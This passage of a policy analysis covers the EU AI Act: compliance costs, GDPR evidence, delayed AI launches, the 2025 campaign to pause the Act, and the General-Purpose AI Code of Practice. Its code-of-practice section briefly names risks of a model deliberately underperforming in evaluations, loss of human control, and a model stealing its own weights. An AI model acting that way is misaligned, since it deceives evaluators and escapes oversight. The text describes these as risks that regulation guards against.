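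These percentages slightly understate the relative cost of compliance. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again for later models. Renting chips for the final training run costs $14 million to $21 million, and the same compliance bill is 5% to 8% of that. The compliance estimate also omits the cost of incident reporting, a delayed release, and protecting the model's weights from theft, which could cost far more than a few salaries.

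Even if The Future Society underestimated the cost of compliance tenfold, complying would add only 0.7% to what the largest developers invest in a model trained with 10^26 operations.

### What the GDPR studies can show

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect on the economy. Critics have pointed instead to the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025) quotes a 2025 speech in which Draghi said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American firms.

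The 20% figure comes from the same research as the falls in data storage and processing that Draghi cited in his report. The economist Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a large cloud provider before and after the GDPR took effect. They inferred the 20% increase from firms' behaviour rather than from observed prices. European firms cut back on data roughly as they would have if it had become 20% more expensive.

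This is good evidence that an EU digital law can change how companies operate. Other research supports this. Bruegel cites a study by Peukert and colleagues that found the market for web technology became more concentrated after the GDPR, which fits the idea that large firms absorb fixed compliance costs more easily. Martens adds that several studies found less investment in online consumer services, and he rejects the EU's claim that its rules attract investment by creating trust.

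The GDPR's effects are weak evidence of what the AI Act will do. The GDPR applies to almost any business that has customers or staff, while the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. A 20% increase in the cost of data also raises a company's total costs by much less than 20%.

Bruegel's objection is that the GDPR makes data more expensive on purpose, by telling companies to collect only what they need. American companies outside its reach can collect more. The 20% figure therefore does not show that the law is badly designed. This is right, but it does not help a European firm competing with an American one, and Bruegel accepts that stronger protection can reduce productivity somewhat.

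In a study by von Zahn and colleagues, also cited by Bruegel, removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raised financial costs by 8% to 10%. This is a closer parallel to the high-risk rules, since the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and reduce such bias. Article 55 has no similar requirement and does not restrict the data a developer may train on. To the extent that EU law makes training data scarcer for frontier developers, it does so through the GDPR and copyright law.

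### Which laws delayed AI products

Late launches are the drawback of EU regulation most visible to ordinary users. The AI Act did not cause the best-known delays, though critics often blame it for late launches.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | GDPR |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US | GDPR |
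| Meta AI | Postponed in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple announced a delay in June 2024; launched in April 2025 | Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms |

Martens traces Meta's delay to a request from the Irish data protection authority. European regulators doubted that the company had a sufficient legal basis for training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple decided to delay without an order from any authority.

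All four delays began before the AI Act entered into force, and more than a year before its model rules applied. Postponing or weakening the Act would not have brought any of these products to Europe sooner. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, writes that technology firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused launches partly because of the Act, but he names no product. A company that faces several unclear laws may not know which one led it to delay a launch.

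### Uncertainty, or capital and markets

The Act could still have contributed to a gap that is older than it, because investors can react to a law before it applies. Meyers explains that investors in AI commit large sums years before they can expect a profit, so they care about what the rules will be later. The Act lets the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list and change the criteria for systemic risk. When Meyers was writing, in 2025, it was also unclear which companies counted as providers of a general-purpose model, and some feared that the code of practice would add duties the law did not contain. An investor might fund a lightly regulated product and then see its business case disappear when the rules change.

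Overlapping laws make this worse. Graux and colleagues found that a single AI system can require both an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights under the Act and a data protection assessment under the GDPR, with different procedures and supervisors. They concluded that this duplication deters companies from using AI, delays products, and may hurt small European firms more than multinationals.

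This mechanism is plausible, but it does not easily explain the gap in frontier models. Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models only in June 2023, when OpenAI and Google were already well ahead. A company also cannot escape Article 55 by moving to California unless it gives up the European market. A European start-up is at a disadvantage mainly because it will probably depend on European customers at first.

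Martens emphasises that European start-ups lack computing power, investors who can finance it, and an established business through which to sell their models. Microsoft, for example, can put AI into its office software, and Google can put it into search. Europe has few companies like these, so its start-ups turn to American partners. Martens says uncertainty about the Act adds to these problems.

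The fragmentation of the European market also matters. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (de Streel and Meyers, 2025) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that barriers between EU countries are equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. The paper was written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the project's supporters. De Streel and Meyers criticize the quality of EU rules, but they suspect that poor regulation is a symptom of weak institutions, because the EU has failed for decades to carry out reforms that its own advisers recommended.

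Start-ups give similar reasons. In a survey by Amazon Web Services, up to four in ten European start-ups said they would consider moving abroad to grow. *America and Europe have taken different routes on trying to 'control AI'* (Cassidy, 2026) lists their main reasons as funding (56%), faster international growth (50%), access to global markets (46%) and lower operating costs (45%). Amazon Web Services also found that businesses spend 42% of their IT budgets on compliance, though this covers far more than AI.

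Energy prices probably explain less of the lag than people assume. Cassidy reports that electricity in Europe can cost two to three times as much as in the United States. But The Future Society estimates that energy accounts for only €0.9 million of the €234 million invested in a model at the threshold, so tripling the price of energy would add less than 1% to the total. Expensive power is a bigger handicap for data centres that serve users around the clock.

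Capital and market size therefore explain much more of the gap than the AI Act does, though other regulation may still have contributed. Divergent national rules are one reason the market is fragmented, and there is solid evidence that the GDPR has done harm. A single EU law can reduce fragmentation if it replaces 27 national ones and the authorities apply it consistently. Consistency is easier to achieve for the frontier obligations because they have a single supervisor.

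### The evidence for simplification

The Commission put the savings from its proposed changes to the Act at €297 million to €433 million a year. Its staff document shows where the money would come from:

| Change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Delaying the high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68 million to €204 million |
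| Less work for national authorities | €3.7 million |
| Lighter documentation for companies just above the small-business limit | €2.5 million |
| Fewer entries in the EU database | €0.15 million |

The largest item, savings on training, is little more than a guess, because the officials assumed that each of the roughly 222,750 EU companies that use AI would save €1,000. It also had little to do with helping smaller firms in particular. Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million from easing rules such as documentation for smaller companies, but that figure matches the training and documentation items combined, and documentation makes up only about 1% of it.

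The saving from the delay may be too low. The Commission assumed that compliance without standards would cost 34% more, based on a survey of companies that had volunteered to prepare for the Act early. A fifth of them expected costs to rise by over 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, 27% expected 20% to 50%, and the other 40% gave no figure. Using 80% for the top group and the midpoints for the next two reproduces the Commission's average:

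(0.20 × 80) + (0.133 × 65) + (0.267 × 35) ≈ 34

This average counts everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57% and the saving is €113 million to €340 million. Industry could fairly have asked for the higher number, although the survey participants volunteered and may not represent other firms.

None of the itemised savings comes from the duties in Articles 53 and 55. For several other changes, the officials wrote that they had "no reliable evidence or estimate of compliance cost".

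Bruegel made this lack of evidence its main criticism on 20 November 2025, the day after the Commission published the proposal. It argued that the Commission was deregulating without proper impact assessments, hiding that some people would lose protection, and treating the American technology sector as the standard to match. It added that regulation was "probably not the most important" cause of Europe's problems. Bruegel was equally critical of the Commission's earlier work. In a sample of 14 major digital initiatives since 2019, it found no impact assessment that mentioned a possible negative effect on growth.

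The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), had already described the amendments as "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options that an impact assessment could meaningfully compare. It offered the staff document in place of an impact assessment. The Commission had also defended its simplification proposals more generally by saying that full assessments would take too long.

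The Commission had little time, since the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than nine months. The claim that there were no options to compare is harder to accept, because the Commission could have considered a shorter delay or one only for small firms. Its staff acknowledged that postponement would delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate without estimating how many people it would affect.

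## Calls to stop the clock, February to September 2025

On 29 January 2025, the European Commission turned Draghi's report into a five-year programme. *A Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025) attributed Europe's weak growth mainly to a lack of innovation. The Commission added that high energy prices and "a high regulatory burden" were putting pressure on companies. It promised simpler rules, but it also listed the AI Act among the laws that had given digital companies a stable framework. By early July, several governments and dozens of chief executives wanted to postpone the Act. The broad complaint about regulation had become a specific demand because the technical standards were late.

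### The Paris summit

US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI summit* (2025) quotes his warning to foreign governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies: "America cannot and will not accept that." The United States refused to sign a declaration on safe and inclusive AI that more than 60 countries, including China, supported. Britain also refused, but *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reports that the British government wanted the text to deal more fully with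 national security.

At the same summit, von der Leyen defended the AI Act for giving 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She then conceded that "we have to make it easier, we have to cut red tape". The Commission had made simplification a priority two weeks before Vance spoke, so he did not prompt that promise.

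Von der Leyen also welcomed €150 billion in pledges from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 European companies. The group, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, launched at the summit. Five months later it organised the best-known letter against the Act's timetable.

In April the Commission followed up with an action plan on AI. According to Freshfields' *AI Continent Action plan calls for simplification of EU data rules*, the Commission promised templates, guidelines and a help desk to make the Act workable, and said it would study the Act's effects before proposing more laws on AI. It did not yet offer companies more time.

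### The withdrawal of the liability directive

On the day of Vance's speech, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the directive's two main tools. A court could have ordered a company to disclose technical documentation once a claimant had shown that the claim was plausible. If the claimant proved the rest of the case, such as fault and damage, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the damage, unless the company showed otherwise. Outsiders can rarely trace what went wrong inside an AI system, so this presumption could have decided many cases.

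The Commission said it withdrew the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, rejected this explanation. In IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, he blamed lobbyists who saw any liability rule as a threat to their business models, and accused the Commission of caving in to large technology firms. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the decision to Vance's speech in Paris.

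The timing is weak evidence for that link. Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025) noted that the proposal had made no significant progress since 2022, and Verfassungsblog judged that its prospects were already poor before the summit. Voss's account is harder to dismiss, because months of lobbying could have caused the deadlock that the Commission gave as its reason for the withdrawal. Still, Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) reported that the Commission dropped 37 proposals in the same programme, so the withdrawals extended well beyond AI law.

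The withdrawal left the AI Act itself unchanged. The directive was meant to complement the Act, which tries to prevent harm, by making it easier for victims to claim compensation afterwards. Victims can still sue under national law or the EU's revised product liability law, which applies to software. But the product liability law covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of data, and a manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale.

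### Late standards

The case for delaying the high-risk rules was much better than the general case against the Act. A vendor of a CV-ranking tool, for example, was due to comply from 2 August 2026, but CEN and CENELEC had not finished the harmonised standards meant to set out how to do so.

According to DigitalEurope's *Digital simplification package* (2025), a list of demands that the trade association published on 4 June, the Commission's revised request called for the standards to be available by August 2025, a year before companies needed them. The package also reports an internal estimate by the joint committee drafting the standards that the first ones might not be ready before mid-2026, and the full set not before December 2026. On those estimates, the vendor would have had a few weeks to adapt to the first standards, and would have been bound by some requirements for at least four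 months before there were standards for them.

DigitalEurope attributes the late standards to the novelty of the law. The Act's requirements reflect European priorities, so the committee could not simply adapt existing international standards and often had to start from scratch. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), a civil society letter signed by 43 organisations and nine individual experts, says that industry was mainly responsible for the delay and was now using it as an argument. Both explanations may be partly right. The letter does not show that companies slowed the work deliberately, but its point about incentives still holds, because if the rules start only when the standards are finished, companies that help to write the standards can gain time by working slowly.

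Makers of regulated products also risked delays in certification. Before selling many medical devices, for example, a manufacturer needs a certificate from an approved testing organisation. DigitalEurope reports that only about 20 of the 44 organisations approved for medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act as well, so even manufacturers that knew how to comply might have had to wait for a certificate.

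DigitalEurope concedes in a footnote, however, that companies can show they comply with the Act without a standard, at a higher cost. If standards are late, Article 41 also allows the Commission to write "common specifications" that give companies the same presumption of conformity. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish this power, arguing that the prospect of official specifications discourages companies from investing in standards. This weakens its case, because it asked for relief on the grounds that standards were missing while opposing the quickest way to replace them.

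The code of practice for general-purpose models was due by 2 May 2025 but missed that date after complaints about the drafts, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025). Companies would have to comply with Articles 53 and 55 from 2 August, so the argument for delay sounds the same as for high-risk systems, but it is weaker. The Commission could not fine a model provider until August 2026, which left companies a year to adjust after the duties began. The rules also applied to far fewer companies, many of which had a head start over small vendors of recruitment software because they had taken part in drafting the code.

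### DigitalEurope's proposals

DigitalEurope wanted each requirement for high-risk systems to apply automatically 12 months after the Commission published the relevant standard, rather than on a new fixed date. If the last standards had appeared in December 2026, the last requirements would have applied from December 2027, the month the Digital Omnibus later set for Annex III systems. DigitalEurope also wanted to remove products such as machinery and medical devices from the Act's direct scope and let the Commission add AI requirements to the existing laws on those products when necessary.

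The Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring into compliance any general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025. DigitalEurope's main request on general-purpose models was to exempt these older ones permanently from everything except the duties on copyright and training data, unless the provider changed them enough to count as new models. It argued that companies might otherwise withdraw older models and break the products built on them. But under this exemption, a developer could have kept improving an old frontier model without ever coming under Article 55, as long as each change stayed below the limit for a new model.

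DigitalEurope also asked the EU to delete the Commission's right to see source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model, because authorities might fail to keep the code safe. It used "source code" to mean only the human-readable programs, not the weights or training data. The deletion would have left the obligations on frontier models unchanged but made compliance somewhat harder to check. DigitalEurope also proposed making the AI Office independent, particularly the staff who evaluate models with systemic risk, so that politicians could not interfere with enforcement. That could have made compliance easier to check.

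### What the governments wanted

Poland, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, put a possible delay on the agenda for a ministers' meeting on 6 June. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, reports that Poland proposed postponing the parts of digital laws for which standards were missing. The EU had recently delayed its corporate sustainability laws in the same way, also under the name "stop the clock".

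Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, explained the position a few days later to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He wanted any delay to depend on whether the compliance tools were ready, which for models meant the code of practice. He opposed an unconditional pause because a fixed six-month extension might end with the standards still unfinished. But an open-ended condition might mean that the rules never applied.

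Standerski admitted that an amending law could not arrive before the model rules took effect in August. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement them. This would have done little for model providers, because Articles 53 and 55 would still have bound them directly, under the AI Office's supervision.

Czechia's deputy minister of industry, Jan Kavalírek, asked for more, telling the meeting that companies needed extra time because the Act was so large and complex. According to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Kavalírek wanted a two-year delay for everything that did not yet apply, which in June still included the model rules. heise online's *AI Regulation* describes a delay for only some of those parts. Germany was open to later deadlines because of the missing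 standards. Spain's minister, Óscar López, said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." He supported simplification but not deregulation.

Andrews reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the ministers a partial delay was possible if the standards and guidance came late. She also complained that talk of a delay was already making companies less willing to prepare. At that point the Commission's internal discussions covered only the high-risk rules, according to Bertuzzi.

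Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, at first complained only in general terms. In February he told a technology conference in Stockholm that Europe could become "some kind of a museum" without faster growth, as Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI* (2025) reported. By late June he was objecting to the Act itself. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quotes him telling the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect "without there being common standards". He took the demand for a pause to a summit of EU leaders that week, the first head of government to do so, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). In July he wrote to von der Leyen asking for a grace period, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification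 package* (2025) later reported. Kristersson spoke of pausing the Act, but his argument about missing standards supports a delay of the high-risk rules, since nobody was writing harmonised standards for models.

### The two letters

Kristersson's stand inspired Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, to draft a letter for start-ups and investors. Sifted published it on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Its close to 30 supporters included a founder of Lovable, whose software builds apps, and the chief operating officer of Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video. They called the planned rollout a "rushed ticking time bomb". Julia Elf, a co-founder of Schildt's new company, told Sifted that larger companies could afford the lawyers and compliance staff, while start-ups might lose investors or leave.

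Elf's reasoning fits the high-risk rules well, because fixed costs weigh most on small vendors. But *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (MLex, 2025) reports that the signatories' main evidence was the late code of practice, which addresses developers of general-purpose models. Most start-ups that build products on other companies' models have none of those developers' duties. They stand to gain from the duties, since Article 53 entitles them to information about the models they use. Some had reason to worry in June 2025, because the Commission had not yet explained when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

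The EU AI Champions Initiative published its open letter on 3 July. The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reported 46 signatories, including executives of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz; the initiative's own copy later listed 58. As in 2023, most signatories ran companies that buy AI, but Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, also signed. The signatories urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. This would have delayed the duties for models until August 2027 and those for Annex III systems until August 2028.

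The executives wanted the two-year delay to give companies time to prepare and to allow "further simplification of the new rules". The need to prepare justifies a delay until the standards are ready, but simplification requires lawmakers to reopen the content of the Act, and companies that expect lighter rules have little reason to prepare for the existing ones. The letter's only specific reason for delaying the rules on models was that the code had not come out, and it was published within weeks, in July.

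| Who asked | What they wanted | For how long | General-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalEurope, 4 June | Later start for high-risk rules | 12 months after each standard | No general delay, but a permanent exemption for most duties on existing models |
| Poland, June | Delay where compliance tools are missing | Until the tools are ready | Yes, if the code was late |
| Czechia, 6 June | Delay of rules not yet in application | Two years | Yes, in Andrews's account |
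| Sweden, June and July | A pause, later a grace period | No length reported | Unclear; the reason given was missing standards |
| Start-ups and investors, 30 June | A pause of the Act | Until the law was clear | Yes |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July | A stop for the main remaining duties | Two years | Yes |
| Draghi, 16 September | A pause of the high-risk stage | Until the drawbacks were better understood | No |

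### Pressure from the United States

American business supported the European campaign. On the day of the ministers' meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce endorsed Poland's idea and called the Act overly broad and unclear. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, argued that the August deadline for models was too soon with the code still unfinished. Alphabet and Meta also urged the Commission to delay the Act, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*. Both companies had a more direct interest in the model rules than Airbus or Lufthansa, because they would have to comply with Article 55.

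The US government, which also objected to the draft code, had more leverage than any company. Kroet and Genovese report in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that President Trump threatened in August to impose "substantial additional tariffs" on countries with laws aimed at American technology firms. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory. Europe's dependence on American defence made such threats harder to ignore. Draghi noted in September that people had cited this dependence as a reason for accepting a trade deal largely on American terms.

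The effect of American pressure is hard to separate from that of European demands, because both pushed in the same direction. The Polish, Czech and Swedish governments had their own arguments, and the standards would have been late under any American president. American pressure probably mattered more for the model rules, where the practical case for delay was weak and most of the companies affected were American. But the duties in those rules still took effect on 2 August as planned, in the same month as Trump's threat.

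### The Commission's refusal and the replies

The Commission rejected the executives' request within a day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July (Zawya, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). He also ruled out a grace period and said the deadlines were in the law.

The Commission cannot suspend a law by itself, as Regnier said, but it can propose an amendment at any time, which is what the executives had asked it to do. The legal deadlines were therefore not a reason to refuse. The refusal was also less final than it sounded. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described it as the position "at this stage", and Virkkunen said around the same time that she would decide by late August, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. In November the Commission proposed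 delaying the high-risk rules until standards were ready, according to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), but it kept to its refusal on the model rules.

Opponents of a delay replied on 9 July in EDRi's letter, whose signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumers' organisation BEUC and academics such as Mireille Hildebrandt and Karen Yeung. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary, and asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. They feared that a targeted amendment would grow, as they believed had happened when the Commission set out to simplify its sustainability laws. They also noted that the Commission had not yet created the advisory forum through which the Act gives civil society a formal voice.

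The letter's signatories reasonably warned that an amendment could grow, since the executives openly wanted the extra time to rewrite the rules. But the signatories blamed industry for the late standards without explaining how a small firm like the CV tool's vendor, which had no part in writing those standards, should comply on time.

Other critics of delay focused on the model rules. In May, contributors to Fortune (2025) had called the claim that cutting AI safeguards would promote innovation "a red herring". They argued that start-ups needed relief from red tape across the single market, and that the companies using the code would mostly be global giants. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Zenner still wanted regulators to make the best of the law. He worried about the EU's credibility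 and thought the worst outcome would be for it to appear to give up its plans at the first opposition.

### Draghi's narrower demand

Draghi returned to the AI Act in a speech on 16 September 2025, at a conference marking the first anniversary of his report. He called the Act a source of uncertainty, but said that its first rules, including the bans, had taken effect without serious trouble. In his view, the Commission's guidelines and the codes of practice, which most of the large developers had signed, had made it clearer who was responsible for what. He wanted to pause only the next stage, on high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Draghi 2025, full text in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*).

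His position on models had softened since 2024, when his report used the extra duties above the compute threshold as its example of excessive precaution. He no longer mentioned the threshold, and he asked for less than the executives had in July. But his condition for ending the pause, that the drawbacks be understood, was vague. A regulator learns most about a rule's drawbacks by applying it, so such a pause could go on indefinitely. An official could at least check whether Poland's condition, that the standards be ready, had been met.

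At the same event, von der Leyen announced a forthcoming package to simplify digital laws and did not mention pausing the Act (*Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen*, 2025).

Draghi then made a broader demand, which attracted less attention. He said enforcement should rest on "ex post assessment" (assessment after the fact), "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". He did not elaborate, and the effect on the frontier obligations would depend on what counted as a demonstrated risk.

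If test results count as demonstrated risk, not much would change. If an evaluation found that a new model could plan and carry out a cyberattack without help, the AI Office could demand safeguards before anyone had used the model for a crime. Developers would still have to run the evaluations that Article 55 requires. The main difference would be that the rules applied based on a model's measured abilities instead of the computation used to train it, which would answer Draghi's earlier complaint about the threshold.

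If only real-world harm counted as grounds for enforcement, the frontier obligations would lose most of their force. The duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks could stay in the statute, but a company could neglect them without penalty until something went wrong. The AI Office would depend mainly on reports of serious incidents, and it might be unable to prove that a particular model had contributed to an attack. Waiting for harm makes least sense for cybersecurity, because a fine cannot recover stolen model weights.

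There are good arguments for enforcement after harm occurs instead of tests before release. Tests can miss real dangers and flag imaginary ones, and developers of harmless models still have to pay for them. Later enforcement concentrates the cost on companies that do damage. It works well when the damage is limited, investigators can trace it, and the company can afford to pay for it. Those conditions are least likely to hold for risks that can spread at scale, and the Act reserves its frontier obligations for those risks.

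Such a system also needs a way to make companies pay. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims claim compensation, but the Commission had announced seven months before Draghi spoke that it would withdraw the proposal. Without the directive, fines from the AI Office would have had to provide much of the deterrent against careless development.

Draghi's demand would not necessarily have required an amendment. The Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release, so the AI Office already does much of its checking afterwards. The Office could move towards Draghi's approach without any change to Article 55 by opening cases only after an incident.

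## The code of practice and the companies that refused to sign it

Independent experts were still writing the code of practice when calls to pause the AI Act began, and industry lobbied them too. Companies got a shorter code with less paperwork but failed to make outside testing of models optional. Except for Meta, the leading American and European developers then signed at least the safety chapter.

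### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the Commission's announcement in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

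A public consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The chairs published their first draft on 14 November, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The work was rushed. Participants had two weeks to comment on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the chairs took another three weeks to produce the next one. In the second draft, they warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. They delivered the final text on 10 July, about ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties took effect.

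Model developers had more access than most other participants. Everyone could answer the written surveys and take part in the working groups, but the chairs also held workshops for providers. The workshops had a practical reason, since developers know which tests are feasible and would have to carry them out. They still gave developers an extra chance to argue their case.

### What a signatory must do

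The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Suppose a company training such a model notices that it is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The company first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces the risks of its models. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

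Next, the company identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. In this case, one scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

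The company then decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a lower tier might cover models that find flaws with an expert's guidance, and a higher tier might cover models that break into well-defended networks by themselves. The company must justify its tiers and add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities. But no limit applies to all developers, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the code.

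The evaluations must be at least state of the art. Testers must draw out as much of the model's capability as a capable criminal could, and guard against the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms. They need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, which Samwald and colleagues put at 20 business days or more for most evaluations. The company must usually bring in independent outside evaluators too. It then estimates the probability and severity of harm, and may use a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

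If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards, such as filtering the model's answers or limiting access to vetted users, and then repeat the assessment. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by employees or by the model itself.

By the time it releases a model, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. The company includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and describes its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It does not need the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends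 an interim version first. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report at least every six months.

After release, the company must report serious incidents within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as a breach of fundamental-rights law. It must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

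### How the list of risks shrank

The sharpest public dispute over the drafts was about which risks every signatory must examine. In the third draft, the chairs moved risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy to an optional list. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Virkkunen that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

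The chairs had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The digital rights group CDT called this reading too narrow. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that systemic risk under the Act also grows with a model's reach, and that a bias in one widely used model can spread to thousands of products. It also cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

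The chairs answered that other laws deal with these risks better. CDT's reply is persuasive. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool, for example, must check its own product for bias but cannot retrain the underlying language model. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), added that a future harmonised standard might copy the omission.

The final chapter partly restores the duty by requiring signatories to consider non-discrimination, privacy and other rights when they list possible risks. However, only risks specific to high-impact capabilities stay on the list, so a company can still exclude ordinary bias. The overall change narrowed the duty and benefited developers, but little evidence links it to lobbying, and the wording of the Act can explain it on its own.

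Industry also failed to shorten the list of compulsory risks further. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for removing harmful manipulation on the grounds that it depends heavily on the product built around a model, but the chairs kept it on the list.

### Outside evaluation, reporting and security

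The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) committed signatories to obtaining independent outside risk assessments before releasing a model, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. CDT welcomed this as stronger than the previous draft. The industry paper argued that outside assessment should be voluntary because there were few qualified assessors and the Act's preamble lets providers choose between internal and external testing.

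The final chapter still requires companies to bring in outsiders, but only to evaluate the model, whereas the third draft had them assess its systemic risks more generally. A company can do without them if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It can also do without them if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that counts as safe. This second exception is of little use for a new flagship model, because it applies only if the new model does not score materially higher than the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks.

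The industry paper had more success with reporting. It objected to an assessment that providers would have had to send the AI Office four weeks after notifying it of a new model, usually before training had finished. The assessment would have contained forecasts of the model's capabilities and plans for reducing its risks. The paper proposed deleting it and moving the useful parts into the framework and the Model Report, and the final chapter does roughly that. The Office still receives the framework early, but it learns less about the particular model while the company is training it. This weakened the reporting duty, though an early forecast might have been unreliable.

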